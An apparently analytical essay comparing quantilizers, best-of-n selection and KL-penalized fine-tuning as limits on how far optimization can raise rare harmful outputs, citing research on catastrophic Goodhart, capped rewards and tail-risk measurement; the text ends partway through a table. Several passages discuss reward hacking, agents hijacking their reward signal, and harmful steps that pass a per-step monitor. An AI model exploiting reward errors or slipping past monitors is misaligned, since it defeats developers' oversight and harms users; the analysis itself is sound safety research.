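The cost bound needs a limit on the largest ratio, but a KL penalty limits only the average of the log ratio. A policy can therefore make a rare response vastly more likely at little cost, as long as the response stays uncommon. Suppose an event has probability ε under the base distribution, and a policy raises it to p while leaving everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is then

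p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)),

and no policy can raise the event to p with a smaller one. Best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.40 nats. The table shows how likely an event can become under any policy with that divergence, and under best-of-10 with any selector.

| Probability under the base distribution | Highest probability at 1.40 nats | Highest probability under best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
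| 1 in 1,000 | 29% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 13% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 8% | 1 in 100 million |

If an event has a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution and does a million units of harm, its expected harm is 1 under the base distribution and at most 10 under best-of-10. A policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-10 can raise the event's probability to about 13%, for an expected harm of about 130,000. If the event were a thousand times rarer, the best-of-10 limit on its probability would fall a thousandfold, but the KL limit would only fall to 8%.

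The ideal KL-regularized policy reaches this limit whenever the rare event scores far enough above the other responses. If all other responses tie, the required lead is about 11.9β, or 1.2 points when β = 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1.2-point lead means people would prefer the rare response about 77% of the time. An error of this size would be quite ordinary in a reward model.

### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

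How often a real score would favour rare responses so strongly depends on the tails of the score's errors, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows. In the paper, the score is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. X is the hidden cost in Taylor's notation, although here it can also be negative.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution. When scores are heavy-tailed, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β, so P* does not exist and J has no maximum.

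In their first theorem, Kwa and colleagues prove that if base scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target score and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average score above the target and a KL divergence from the base policy below the limit. Such a policy can be constructed by raising the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) times the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the base policy's probability of scoring above t. In a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

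Suppose that a response from the base model scores above x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. A score above one million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 increases the average score from 1.5 to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. The largest ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the base model is 10 trillion.

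A further theorem extends the result to language models that write one token at a time. If the true utility V is light-tailed, its average under these high-scoring policies approaches a value no higher than the base model's as the KL divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this loss of all the benefit of optimization "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good one once it becomes a target. The theorem doesn't imply that the outputs are harmful, which depends on what the high-scoring errors look like.

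If the true utility V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. A small KL divergence also guarantees a small change in the average of any light-tailed quantity.

Kwa and colleagues prove parallel results for conditioning on a score above a threshold t, which is what a quantilizer with a small q does. If the errors are independent of V and sufficiently heavier-tailed, the average true utility returns to the base average as t increases, because an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme error, which carries no information about V. If the errors have very light tails, the average true utility rises without limit. Heavy tails therefore make a quantilizer useless at very small q, just as they can make a KL-regularized policy useless. But at any given q the quantilizer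 still has its cap of 1/q, which the KL-regularized policy lacks.

Independence is a strong assumption, and a weaker one may not be enough to make the average V grow without limit as the score threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The score has a normal error with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. The average V still stays bounded, because almost all of the most extreme scores come from responses with V between −1 and 1 and large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average as 0, but it is 1, because a higher V within that range makes an extreme score far more likely.

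#### Measurements of reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from the chat model Llama 2. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

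Sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that maximize Starling's score. The best sequence they found would be of little use to a KL-regularized policy. A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama 2 would raise the average score by less than 0.03, while its KL divergence from Llama 2 would be 13.35 nats. The divergence is so large because Llama 2 gives the sequence a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰.

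A KL penalty strongly discourages gibberish that no ordinary model would write, but it does much less to prevent responses that are merely rare. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only about 0.08 nats of KL divergence, and plausible but dangerous advice could easily have a one-in-a-million probability before fine-tuning.

These measurements are encouraging, but light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true utility should prevent over-optimization, yet it still occurs in some experiments. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on the true utility. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why fine-tuning on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

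They also describe how a KL target could make matters worse. Some developers adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence at a chosen value. A model that exploits the score could then raise its average further by exploiting the score less often but more severely, or by letting the quality of its other responses fall. Once the average score is high, letting quality fall gains more score for the same divergence.

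### Percentile rewards

An upper limit on the score makes the largest ratio finite, but not necessarily small. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, if a very rare response scores 1 and the rest score 0, fine-tuning can make that response about 22,000 times as likely. The ratio stays small only if high scores are reasonably common under the base distribution. Using percentiles as scores ensures this, because exactly a tenth of base responses lie above the 90th percentile, however the raw scores are spread.

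Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use percentiles in this way, although their aim was easier training. Fitting P* directly requires its constant Z, which is hard to estimate because rare high scores dominate the average. They calculate that, with normally distributed scores of standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Replacing each score with its percentile u, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives the exact value

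Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The ratio of a response at percentile u is exp(u/β)/Z, which is largest at u = 1, where it equals

1 / (β(1 − exp(−1/β))).

For small β the largest ratio is almost exactly 1/β, so β plays the role of q. At β = 0.1 the largest ratio is 10.0, the KL divergence is 1.30 nats and the mean percentile is 90.0. The table compares this policy with two others that have the same cap. Its last row is a KL optimum for raw scores, assuming they are normally distributed, with β chosen to give the same divergence as best-of-10.

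| Method | Largest ratio | KL (nats) | Mean percentile | Probability of the top millionth of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 2.30 | 95.0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 90.9 | 1 in 100,000 |
| KL optimum, percentile reward, β = 0.1 | 10 | 1.30 | 90.0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| KL optimum, normal raw scores | no limit | 1.40 | 88.2 | about 1 in 1,000 |

With percentile rewards, the KL optimum behaves almost like best-of-10. With raw scores, the highest-scoring responses become about a hundred times more common than under the other methods, even though normal scores are light-tailed and the average response is slightly worse. If a scoring error has put harmful responses in the top millionth, they also become about a hundred times more common.

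Using percentiles also caps the ratio at the same value for every prompt. With raw scores, the same β can produce a ratio of 3 on one prompt and 3,000 on another, much as a fixed threshold in rejection sampling gives a different q for each prompt.

Matrenok and colleagues consider β useful at values of at most 0.1, which corresponds to caps of at least 10. They estimate percentiles by comparing each training response with responses sampled in advance from the base model, then use regression to fit the log ratio for each training response to its target value. On a set of programming problems, their method raised the average share of tests passed by an 8-billion-parameter model from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. It also showed less bias toward long answers. Using percentiles does not appear to reduce performance much, at least at this scale.

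Percentile rewards suit a pass/fail check less well. If a percentile counts ties, as Matrenok and colleagues' does, and only one response in 10,000 passes, every failing response gets 0.9999 and every passing response gets 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes the passing responses only about 0.1% more likely, while a 0.1-quantilizer would make them ten times as likely. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate constant for scores with few possible values, which makes the training target exact but does not widen the gap between passing and failing rewards.

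Their framework also allows a further transformation of the percentile. One that grew without limit near the top could remove the cap again.

### Capped rewards

A second fix caps the score at some value B and then chooses how it varies below the cap. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The developer first picks any reward between 0 and B, and the language model's response is the KL-regularized optimum for that reward. The developer's goal is to maximize the user's true expected utility, which the paper assumes a reward model captures.

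The best reward provably has only two levels, B for responses whose utility is above a threshold and 0 for those below. The threshold for each prompt equals the average utility that the resulting policy achieves. In one example, a base model answers a political question with a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral answer at 2. Using those values as rewards with β = 1 raises the probability of the neutral answer to only 23%. Exaggerating the difference, with rewards of 0 and 3, raises it to 69%.

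The optimal policy is a blurred quantilizer, like the policy for a pass/fail check. In the trading example, setting exp(B/β) to 9 puts the threshold at an expected profit of 17.8. Plans A, B and C become five times as likely, and every other plan becomes a little over half as likely. The policy's expected profit is also 17.8, compared with 11.4 from raw profits with the same largest ratio and 22 from the quantilizer. By Taylor's theorem, the quantilizer is the best policy when no plan can become more than five times as likely.

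Wang and colleagues tested capped rewards on methods that steer a fixed model as it writes, choosing each token by a mix of its probability and its expected reward. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter model, they increased the strength of the reward, 1/β, from 0.5 to 2. Without a cap, the average score rose, but GPT-4 rated the steered answers at least as good as the unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. A tight cap of 2 on each token's reward prevented the decline in GPT-4's ratings but lowered the scores.

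Capping alone can discard useful distinctions among good responses. For one method tested on a dataset of Reddit questions, a plain cap lowered the average score from 3.10 to 2.96, while a smoothed version of the two-level reward raised it to 3.37. In GPT-4's comparisons, the smoothed version's answers won or tied 66.8% of the time on average against those from the uncapped methods, and 69.6% and 66.7% of the time against those from two other ways of rescaling rewards. These figures include ties, so they overstate how often the smoothed version won.

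The experiments support capping as a way to avoid bad answers, but they do not provide a useful bound on expected harm. The steering applies to every token, so the proven limit on KL divergence is TB/β for a response of T tokens. In one setting, Wang and colleagues used B = 15 and 1/β = 0.5, which puts the limit at 960 nats for a 128-token response. They also picked the highest-rated token at each step instead of sampling, so the output did not follow the distribution in the proof.

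Capping the reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Capping is safest when extreme scores are more likely to reflect mistakes than real differences in value.

### Quantilization by accident?

Some people in AI safety think a KL penalty amounts to quantilization. On this view, developers added the penalty because text degenerated without it, and accidentally did what Taylor had proposed for safety. Korbak and colleagues' account of distribution collapse is consistent with this history, since they explain the penalty by its effect on fluency and diversity.

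Many methods keep a policy near a safe one. The quantilizer differed in its worst-case guarantee, which requires knowing only the sign of the hidden cost and its average under the base distribution. A KL limit provides no comparable guarantee from the same information, as the example of the one-in-a-million event shows.

A KL limit does provide a guarantee to designers who know more. The derivation of P* works for any function, including the hidden cost c. It follows that, for every policy P and every positive number λ,

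expected hidden cost under P ≤ λ × KL(P‖γ) + λ ln(average of exp(c/λ) under γ).

This bound is useful if the average of exp(c/λ) is known to be small, which rules out heavy-tailed costs. But rare disasters dominate that average, and designers know least about them. For the event that does a million units of harm, the bound is about 130,000 units at a KL divergence of 1.40 nats, even with the best choice of λ.

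A KL penalty has a similar purpose to quantilization and a similar effect on typical responses. With percentile rewards, it also nearly matches best-of-n in the worst case. But the reply seems right that a KL penalty with an ordinary reward model offers no comparable guarantee against rare harms.

### Why trained models fall short of the optimum

This analysis describes the ideal policy P*, which a trained model may never reach. If the base model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, the average score under P* is ten standard deviations above the base model's average. The base model produces a response that scores this high about once in 10²³ attempts. Because training uses sampled responses, it would have to reach P* through a long series of intermediate models, and developers usually stop much earlier.

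Sampling also delays the discovery of rare exploits. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports sampling 16 responses to each of 512 prompts per round, or 8,192 responses. A one-in-a-million behaviour would initially appear about once every 122 rounds. A real run can therefore be safer than P* only because it never finds the response that P* makes likely. Once it finds one, each success makes the next more likely, and the run moves closer to P*.

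Fitting errors can also make the trained model differ from the ideal policy, P*. The objective equals a constant minus β × KL(P‖P*), but a small KL divergence from P* still allows a large ratio on a few responses, as with distilled best-of-n. Korbak and colleagues also note that a network with the given architecture may not be able to represent P*. So even percentile rewards, which cap the ratio under P*, don't cap it under the trained model.

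*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the equivalence between KL-regularized fine-tuning and Bayesian inference as only suggestive of what training does. It also points out that stopping at a chosen KL divergence regularizes the model implicitly, and that adding an explicit penalty often makes little difference in practice. But the equivalence probably doesn't hold for implicit regularization, which therefore need not lead toward P*.

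### Who still uses the penalty

Published training reports show that the KL penalty has become optional, especially for models trained to reason. Many of these models are trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a version of GRPO with an explicit KL penalty relative to a reference model.

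DAPO drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from where it started, so restraining it is unnecessary. The system was trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, also omits the penalty, following DAPO.

By the end of 2025, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, described removing the KL term as "common practice". It says removal allows freer updates and did not cause over-optimization or unstable training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, gives a more practical reason: the policy and a reference model did not both fit in the memory of two processors.

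Other developers have kept the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) retains a KL term relative to a reference policy and corrects how earlier versions estimated it. The old estimate had systematic errors, which were most serious for tokens to which the current model assigns much lower probability than the reference does. DPO also uses a frozen reference model, as Lambert describes.

These reports do not establish what the leading closed models use. DAPO states that OpenAI and DeepSeek concealed key training details in their accounts of their reasoning models.

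A developer who keeps the penalty can still weaken it by resetting the reference to the latest model at the start of each stage. If the score and β stay the same, each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so the ideal result after k stages is the same as one stage with a penalty of β/k. Ten stages at β = 1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.1, although the divergence within each stage may look modest. With percentile rewards recalculated at each stage, the caps multiply, so three stages with a cap of 10 together allow a factor of 1,000.

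Even without a KL penalty, most of these systems use clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor in one round. DAPO raises the upper limit from the usual factor of 1.2 to 1.28 so that unlikely tokens have more room to rise. Clipping limits change relative to the previous round's model, so it slows the model's movement away from the base model without limiting the total distance. At a factor of 1.28 per round, a token could become a million times as likely in 56 rounds.

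Without the KL penalty, a pass/fail score no longer determines how likely the model is to give each passing response. Every policy that always passes is optimal, including one that always gives the same rare and harmful passing answer. Olmo 3 reports that removing the penalty caused no over-optimization. This is good evidence about typical performance, but much weaker evidence about harms that occur once in a million responses, which would almost never appear in ordinary evaluations.

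## Long responses, many steps and repeated use

The cost bound applies to whatever the selector chooses among, whether complete responses or single steps. If it picks the best of four complete responses, no response becomes more than four times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If it picks the best of four continuations at each of 20 steps, each step can multiply a response's probability by up to four, so the cap for the whole response is 4²⁰, or about a trillion. The factors also multiply over repeated rounds of filtering and training.

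### Search one step at a time

Some systems build a long response in steps. The model writes several versions of the next step, a scoring model rates them, and the system continues from the best one. With four versions at each of 20 steps, the model writes as much text as it would for four complete responses. Choosing among complete responses would require about a trillion of them to reach the same cap on how much selection can multiply a response's probability. The amount of computation is therefore a poor guide to how strong the selection is.

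Suppose a harmful response requires a particular kind of continuation at each of 20 steps, and the scoring model wrongly favours that continuation whenever it appears. If the continuation has base probability b at each step, it appears among four draws with probability 1 − (1 − b)⁴.

| Base probability at each step | Base probability of the whole response | With the best of 4 whole responses | With the best of 4 at each step |
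|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 1 in 260,000 | 28% |
| 0.25 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 275 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 1.9 billion |

In the top row, each step is something the base model does half the time, so a monitor checking one step at a time would find nothing unusual.

A developer who wants a cap of 10 on the whole response can allow each of the 20 steps a factor of only about 1.12. A quantilizer with that per-step cap discards the worst 11% of continuations at each step. A per-token KL limit also allows more total divergence in longer responses, because the divergences add up across tokens.

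### Choosing among whole runs

An agent's actions affect the world before its next choice, so the natural unit is the trajectory, the full sequence of its actions and their results. Carey therefore treats an entire policy as the "action" in multi-step tasks. In his experiments, he ranked recorded games by total score and trained a model to imitate the best ones. The top eighth of his 380 pinball games provides fewer than 50 to learn from. The trained model still chooses its moves one at a time. In a simulated hopping task, it used the average predicted movement of each joint instead of sampling one, which removes the randomness that the cap depends on.

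Developers can also run an agent several times and keep the best run, if they can undo the others. This works for a programming agent that edits a separate copy of the project in each run. An agent can't take back emails it has sent or trades it has placed, so the harm from every run counts, including the runs that the selector rejects. If ten runs don't affect one another, their total expected harm is ten times that of one run.

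Picking the best run also favours lucky runs. Suppose half of an agent's runs use a safe strategy that always earns 10, and the other half use a gamble that earns 30 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The best of ten runs is a winning gamble 74% of the time. A developer who adopts the winning strategy will usually get the gamble, which earns only 7.5 on average. The cap still holds for the choice of strategy, so luck makes the selection less useful without weakening the safety result. Averaging each strategy's earnings over many runs would reduce the problem, and Taylor's quantilizer avoids it by ranking actions by expected utility.

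Selecting a plan before acting avoids having to undo anything. Suppose the model drafts ten plans, a selector picks one, and the agent carries it out by sampling each action from the base model. Every trajectory is then at most ten times as likely as it would be if the base model had written a single plan and followed it. This factor stays at ten however long the task is, although the base model's expected harm may grow with the task's length.

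### Why developers select at every step

A single choice among whole plans may be too weak for ambitious tasks. If one plan in a billion from the base distribution would cure a disease, a 0.1-quantilizer over plans chooses such a plan with probability at most one in 100 million. Selection at every step can find much rarer plans, but only because the increases in probability multiply across steps. A hundred choices from the top 1% can make a plan up to 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and the result may be a sequence of ordinary human actions that together serve a purpose no human in the base distribution would pursue.

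In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says that limiting the amount of optimization restricts an agent's planning and execution everywhere, so the company doesn't expect the safety benefit to justify the restriction. An alternative is myopic training, which limits the planning horizon. Outcomes beyond that horizon have no effect on the agent, and an overseer's approval can provide the feedback instead. The paper cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who used this method to avoid multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents, including on a programming task.

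Myopic training removes a reason for an agent to plan its steps toward a distant exploit, but it does not cap the probability ratio. If the overseer wrongly approves the same kind of step every time, the per-step factors can still multiply.

### Taylor's problem with repeated decisions

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. She uses two games to show how selecting each part separately differs from selecting the whole. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base distribution is uniform.

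A quantilizer with q = 1/8 can treat the pair of numbers as one action. It then samples from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which make up an eighth of all pairs, so its factor is 8. If it treats the games separately, it picks each number from between 0.875 and 1. Only one base pair in 64 falls there, so the factor is 64. Separate selection earns more (1.875 on average, against 1.667), but it does so under a higher cap. With a total cap of 8, it earns about 1.646 on average, slightly less than selecting pairs.

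The separate quantilizers would be acceptable if the hidden costs of the two games added up. Each game's expected cost is at most 1/q times its base cost, so the total is also at most 1/q times the base total. In the trading example, suppose the program chooses a plan on each of 250 days and the harm on any day depends only on that day's plan. Human traders do 625 units of expected harm over the year, and the 0.2-quantilizer does 3,125, which is only five times as much even though some sequences of plans become 5²⁵⁰ times as likely.

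Taylor also shows how the assumption that harm adds up across decisions can fail. A program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of 50%. Unknown to the designers, another computer records the decisions as zeros and ones and, after a million of them, runs the file as a program. The trading program could therefore spell out the source code of a dangerous AI. No single decision is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, so a bound that assumes additive harm would allow only twice the base harm, even though the harm here comes entirely from the pattern of decisions. Taylor notes that quantilizing each decision independently wouldn't by itself lead to this outcome, which requires a policy that coordinates its choices. She leaves open whether some weaker assumption could allow independent selection while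 ruling out such coordination.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control extends quantilization to decisions that affect later ones. It uses a finite Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a known reward and a hidden cost that is never negative. The designers have a reference policy, which serves as the base distribution, and know that its average hidden cost is at most k.

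Let Z(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s, with later times counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the same share under the reference policy. If M is the largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s), then

average hidden cost = Σ Z(s) c(s) ≤ M × Σ Z₀(s) c(s) ≤ Mk.

This is the cost bound with the probability of an action replaced by the time spent in a state. The quantilal policy maximizes average reward minus Mk, and this maximum is the best true value that the designers can guarantee. An algorithm based on linear programming can find the policy in polynomial time, so it isn't fundamentally harder to compute than an ordinary optimal policy. With the usual geometric time discounting, the policy needs only the current state as input. It generally has to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary optimal policy can always take a fixed action in each state.

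Quantilal control has an advantage over separate caps when decisions build on one another. Suppose human traders are equally likely to raise or cut their borrowing each day, and ten rises in a row would create enough debt to endanger a bank. The chance that human traders do this in a given ten-day period is one in 1,024. A program allowed to make each daily choice with up to twice the human probability could do it every time. Quantilal control directly limits the time spent at that level of debt, however many small decisions lead there.

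The guarantee assumes that the harm at each step depends only on the current state and that these harms add up over time. To cover Taylor's example, the state would have to include the contents of the recorded file, which means up to 2^1,000,000 states. The designers must also know the transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to see which state it is in. Kosoy left unknown environments and partly hidden states to later work.

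For a language model, the state is normally the prompt and all the text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so Z(s)/Z₀(s) is the probability ratio of that text. Quantilal control therefore gives the same cap as a bound on whole responses. It could allow more only if the designers knew that the harm depended on some simpler summary, such as an account balance or the set of files an agent had changed.

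### One choice for a lifetime

The quantilising agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which settles in a random state with an observed reward of at least δ, avoids compounding because it makes only one random choice. Let x be the fraction of states with corrupted rewards, and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The analysis assumes that, for every δ, at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ. The chance of settling in a corrupted state is then at most x/(1 − δ), and the agent earns at least δ in any other state it picks. Its average true reward is therefore at least

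δ × (1 − x/(1 − δ)).

If x is the fraction of states that are corrupted, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √x, which guarantees a true reward of at least (1 − √x)². When 0.1% of the states are corrupted, the agent chooses from roughly the top 3% and loses at most about 0.06 compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same assumptions, agents that maximize the observed reward can lose almost all of the true reward.

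The result depends on choosing among states rather than actions. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to a corrupted state with an observed reward of 1, and the remaining action leads to a good state with a slightly lower reward. An agent that randomizes over actions in one of the common ways ends up in the corrupted state nearly all the time, but an agent that picks one of the two states at random avoids it half the time. Sampling among high-reward policies has a similar flaw, because many policies may get their reward from the same corrupted state.

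Most agents can't earn much by staying in one place, so for them the paper constructs non-overlapping groups of states, each with a policy that earns reward throughout its group. The agent picks a state at random and follows the policy for its group. The construction requires evaluating every fixed policy, so it is only theoretical. Its guarantee is also weak when an agent spends much of its time travelling between rewards.

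The simple agent did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in a small grid with one corrupted tile, whose observed reward was 1 and true reward 0. Goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. The table gives average true rewards over 100 runs. Only the goal tiles and the corrupted tile meet the three thresholds tested (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8), so the agent's definition is enough to calculate the expected result.

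| Goal tiles | Q-learning (a standard algorithm) | Quantilising agent, lowest to highest result | Expected from the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

The results fit the theory with two or four goal tiles but fall short of it with one, so the agent as implemented probably didn't always follow the definition. Individual runs also vary widely around the average, because an agent that happens to pick the corrupted tile stays there. The theory can cover an agent that hijacks its own reward signal by counting the states in which it does so as corrupted. But it assumes the corruption in each state never changes, so it doesn't cover agents whose actions alter how rewards are corrupted.

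### Many separate calls

If a service uses best-of-n to answer many users and no answer affects a later prompt, its expected total harm over any number of calls is at most n times the base model's over the same calls. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer once in a billion calls, and the service handles 100 million calls a day. On average, the base model would then give one harmful answer every ten days, and best-of-10 would give at most one a day. If the service stores its answers and feeds them into later prompts, the calls become steps in one longer process, and the factors of n can multiply.

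Correlation between errors doesn't change the expected total, but it can make many harms happen at once. If errors are independent and average one a day, ten or more will occur on the same day about once in nine million days. But the same reward model judges every call, and many people may ask about the same event, so one flaw in the model can produce many harmful answers on the same day. If this happens on one day in 10,000 and produces 10,000 harmful answers, the average is still one a day.

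Some harms also depend on what many users do at once, and even their expected total can grow by far more than a factor of n. Suppose 1,000 investors ask a model about the same stock, and the price will crash if more than half of them sell. The base model recommends selling 10% of the time, so a crash is practically impossible. If the selector favours that advice, best-of-10 gives it 65% of the time, and a crash is almost certain if the investors follow it. Best-of-10 can make any single answer at most ten times as likely, but it can make a given set of 1,000 answers up to 10^1,000 times as likely.

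## Whether a language model is a safe base distribution

The bound on expected harm is a multiple of the base distribution's expected harm, so it offers little protection if the base model is already dangerous. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 50 responses, best-of-10 can return one about 18% of the time when the selector picks harmful answers whenever they appear.

### Human actions and human text

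Taylor suggests taking the base distribution from human behaviour, and *Quantilization*, an online glossary entry, describes the method as selecting from "a distribution of human-like actions". The argument for trusting such a distribution is that people trade shares and give advice every day, so the harm they do is roughly known.

Such a distribution also needs variety, either from many people or from one person in slightly different circumstances. A perfect predictor of one trader on one morning would give nearly all its probability to a single plan, leaving a quantilizer almost nothing to choose between.

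There is less reason to trust a language model. Developers first train it to predict a huge body of text, which contains fraud and bad medical advice as well as careful work. The prompt then selects a small part of the distribution the model has learned. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes a prompt that introduces the writer as a good person who wants to accomplish the task, but concedes that the model may instead write as someone who only believes they are good.

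A prompt is a strong form of selection. If one document in a billion contains a given prompt, conditioning on that prompt can make the text that follows it up to a billion times as likely as it was in the training data overall. A low rate of harm across all human writing therefore does not show that the responses to a particular prompt are safe.

Most deployed models have also been fine-tuned. This usually makes visibly harmful answers rarer, but it weakens the link to human behaviour, because a KL penalty sets no fixed cap on how much more likely training can make a rare response. A developer can use either the original or the fine-tuned model as the base distribution, and the bound on expected harm holds for both. But each model needs its own evidence of low risk, and records of human behaviour are poor evidence for the fine-tuned one.

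### Power and danger

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that selection increases a language model's danger and its power to the same extent. At q = 1, the model does what a random good person would do. It is very unlikely to take over the world, and just as unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. At a small q, it may write as a brilliant biologist who has the best insight of their life and invents something that happens to make engineered pandemics easier. It may also write as a deceptive AI posing as that biologist. Prompting for an extremely capable person carries a similar risk.

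The post adds that selection takes a lot of computing power. Getting log₂(1/q) bits of optimization requires about 1/q samples, so ten bits requires about 1,000. A larger model may be a better use of that computing power.

The argument is correct about the guarantee, since a 0.01-quantilizer can make a cure or a disaster up to 100 times as likely. The actual increases depend on the ranking. Suppose 1% of responses solve a problem, the score puts all of these at the top, and one response in a million is dangerous, with the same rate among solutions and failures. The 0.01-quantilizer solves the problem every time and is dangerous only once in a million, although the bound allows one in 10,000. Danger rises with power when dangerous responses score well. They plausibly do in the post's examples, because an author capable enough to produce an excellent plan can also do more damage.

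One commenter on the post says that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, in cases where the training distribution is safe and a little filtering is enough. The commenter says quantilizers were never meant to make generative models safer, and expects the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter less than flaws in the training distribution. This seems right for moderate selection, because best-of-10 multiplies the risk by at most 10, while a model's base risk can differ between prompts by several orders of magnitude.

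Taylor's proof needs only a known average for the hidden harm of actions under the base distribution, so the guarantee can hold even if that harm has no upper limit, though another reply warns that it disappears in that case. The lack of a limit does make the average hard to estimate from samples, because a sufficiently rare and harmful action can account for most of it without ever appearing in them.

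A third suggestion is to ask for fairly good research and repeatedly train the model on the results, so that the work it produces when asked for "fairly good" research gradually improves. The post describes this as somewhat better than asking directly for superhuman work, but expresses doubt that a gradual path from ordinary human performance would avoid dangerous models. The probability ratios of successive rounds would also multiply, as in repeated rejection sampling.

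### What clean samples can certify

Suppose a developer draws N independent responses and a reliable check finds nothing harmful. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out every rate for which that chance is below 5%, which leaves an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

After 30,000 clean samples, the limit is about one in 10,000. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact method that splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. This gives a slightly higher upper limit of 1.2 in 10,000.

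Best-of-n selection multiplies this limit by n, so the same 30,000 samples are only enough to certify a harm rate of at most one in 1,000 for best-of-10. Certifying a harm rate of at most t after best-of-n takes about 3n/t clean samples from the base model.

| Selection | Clean samples needed to certify 1 in 1,000 | Clean samples needed to certify 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 3 million |
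| Best-of-10 | 30,000 | 30 million |
| Best-of-100 | 300,000 | 300 million |
| Best-of-10,000 | 30 million | 30 billion |

Testing the selected answers directly does not reduce the amount of text the model must generate. Certifying best-of-100 to one in a million takes 3 million clean answers, and each requires 100 draws, so the total is still 300 million draws. Direct testing needs 100 times fewer harm checks, but its result applies only to the selector tested, while a certificate for the base model covers every selector.

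Both certificates apply only to the tested prompts, in the proportions tested, and only to harms that the check can detect. If the check misses half of the harmful responses, the limit doubles. If it misses a whole category, such as well-hidden flaws in code, samples that pass the check give no information about that category.

### Measured risks

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five small open models 313 harmful questions, without any tricks to bypass their safety training. For each question, they generated one answer by greedy decoding and 10,000 by random sampling, and a judge model rated the answers.

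| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with a harmful answer among 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
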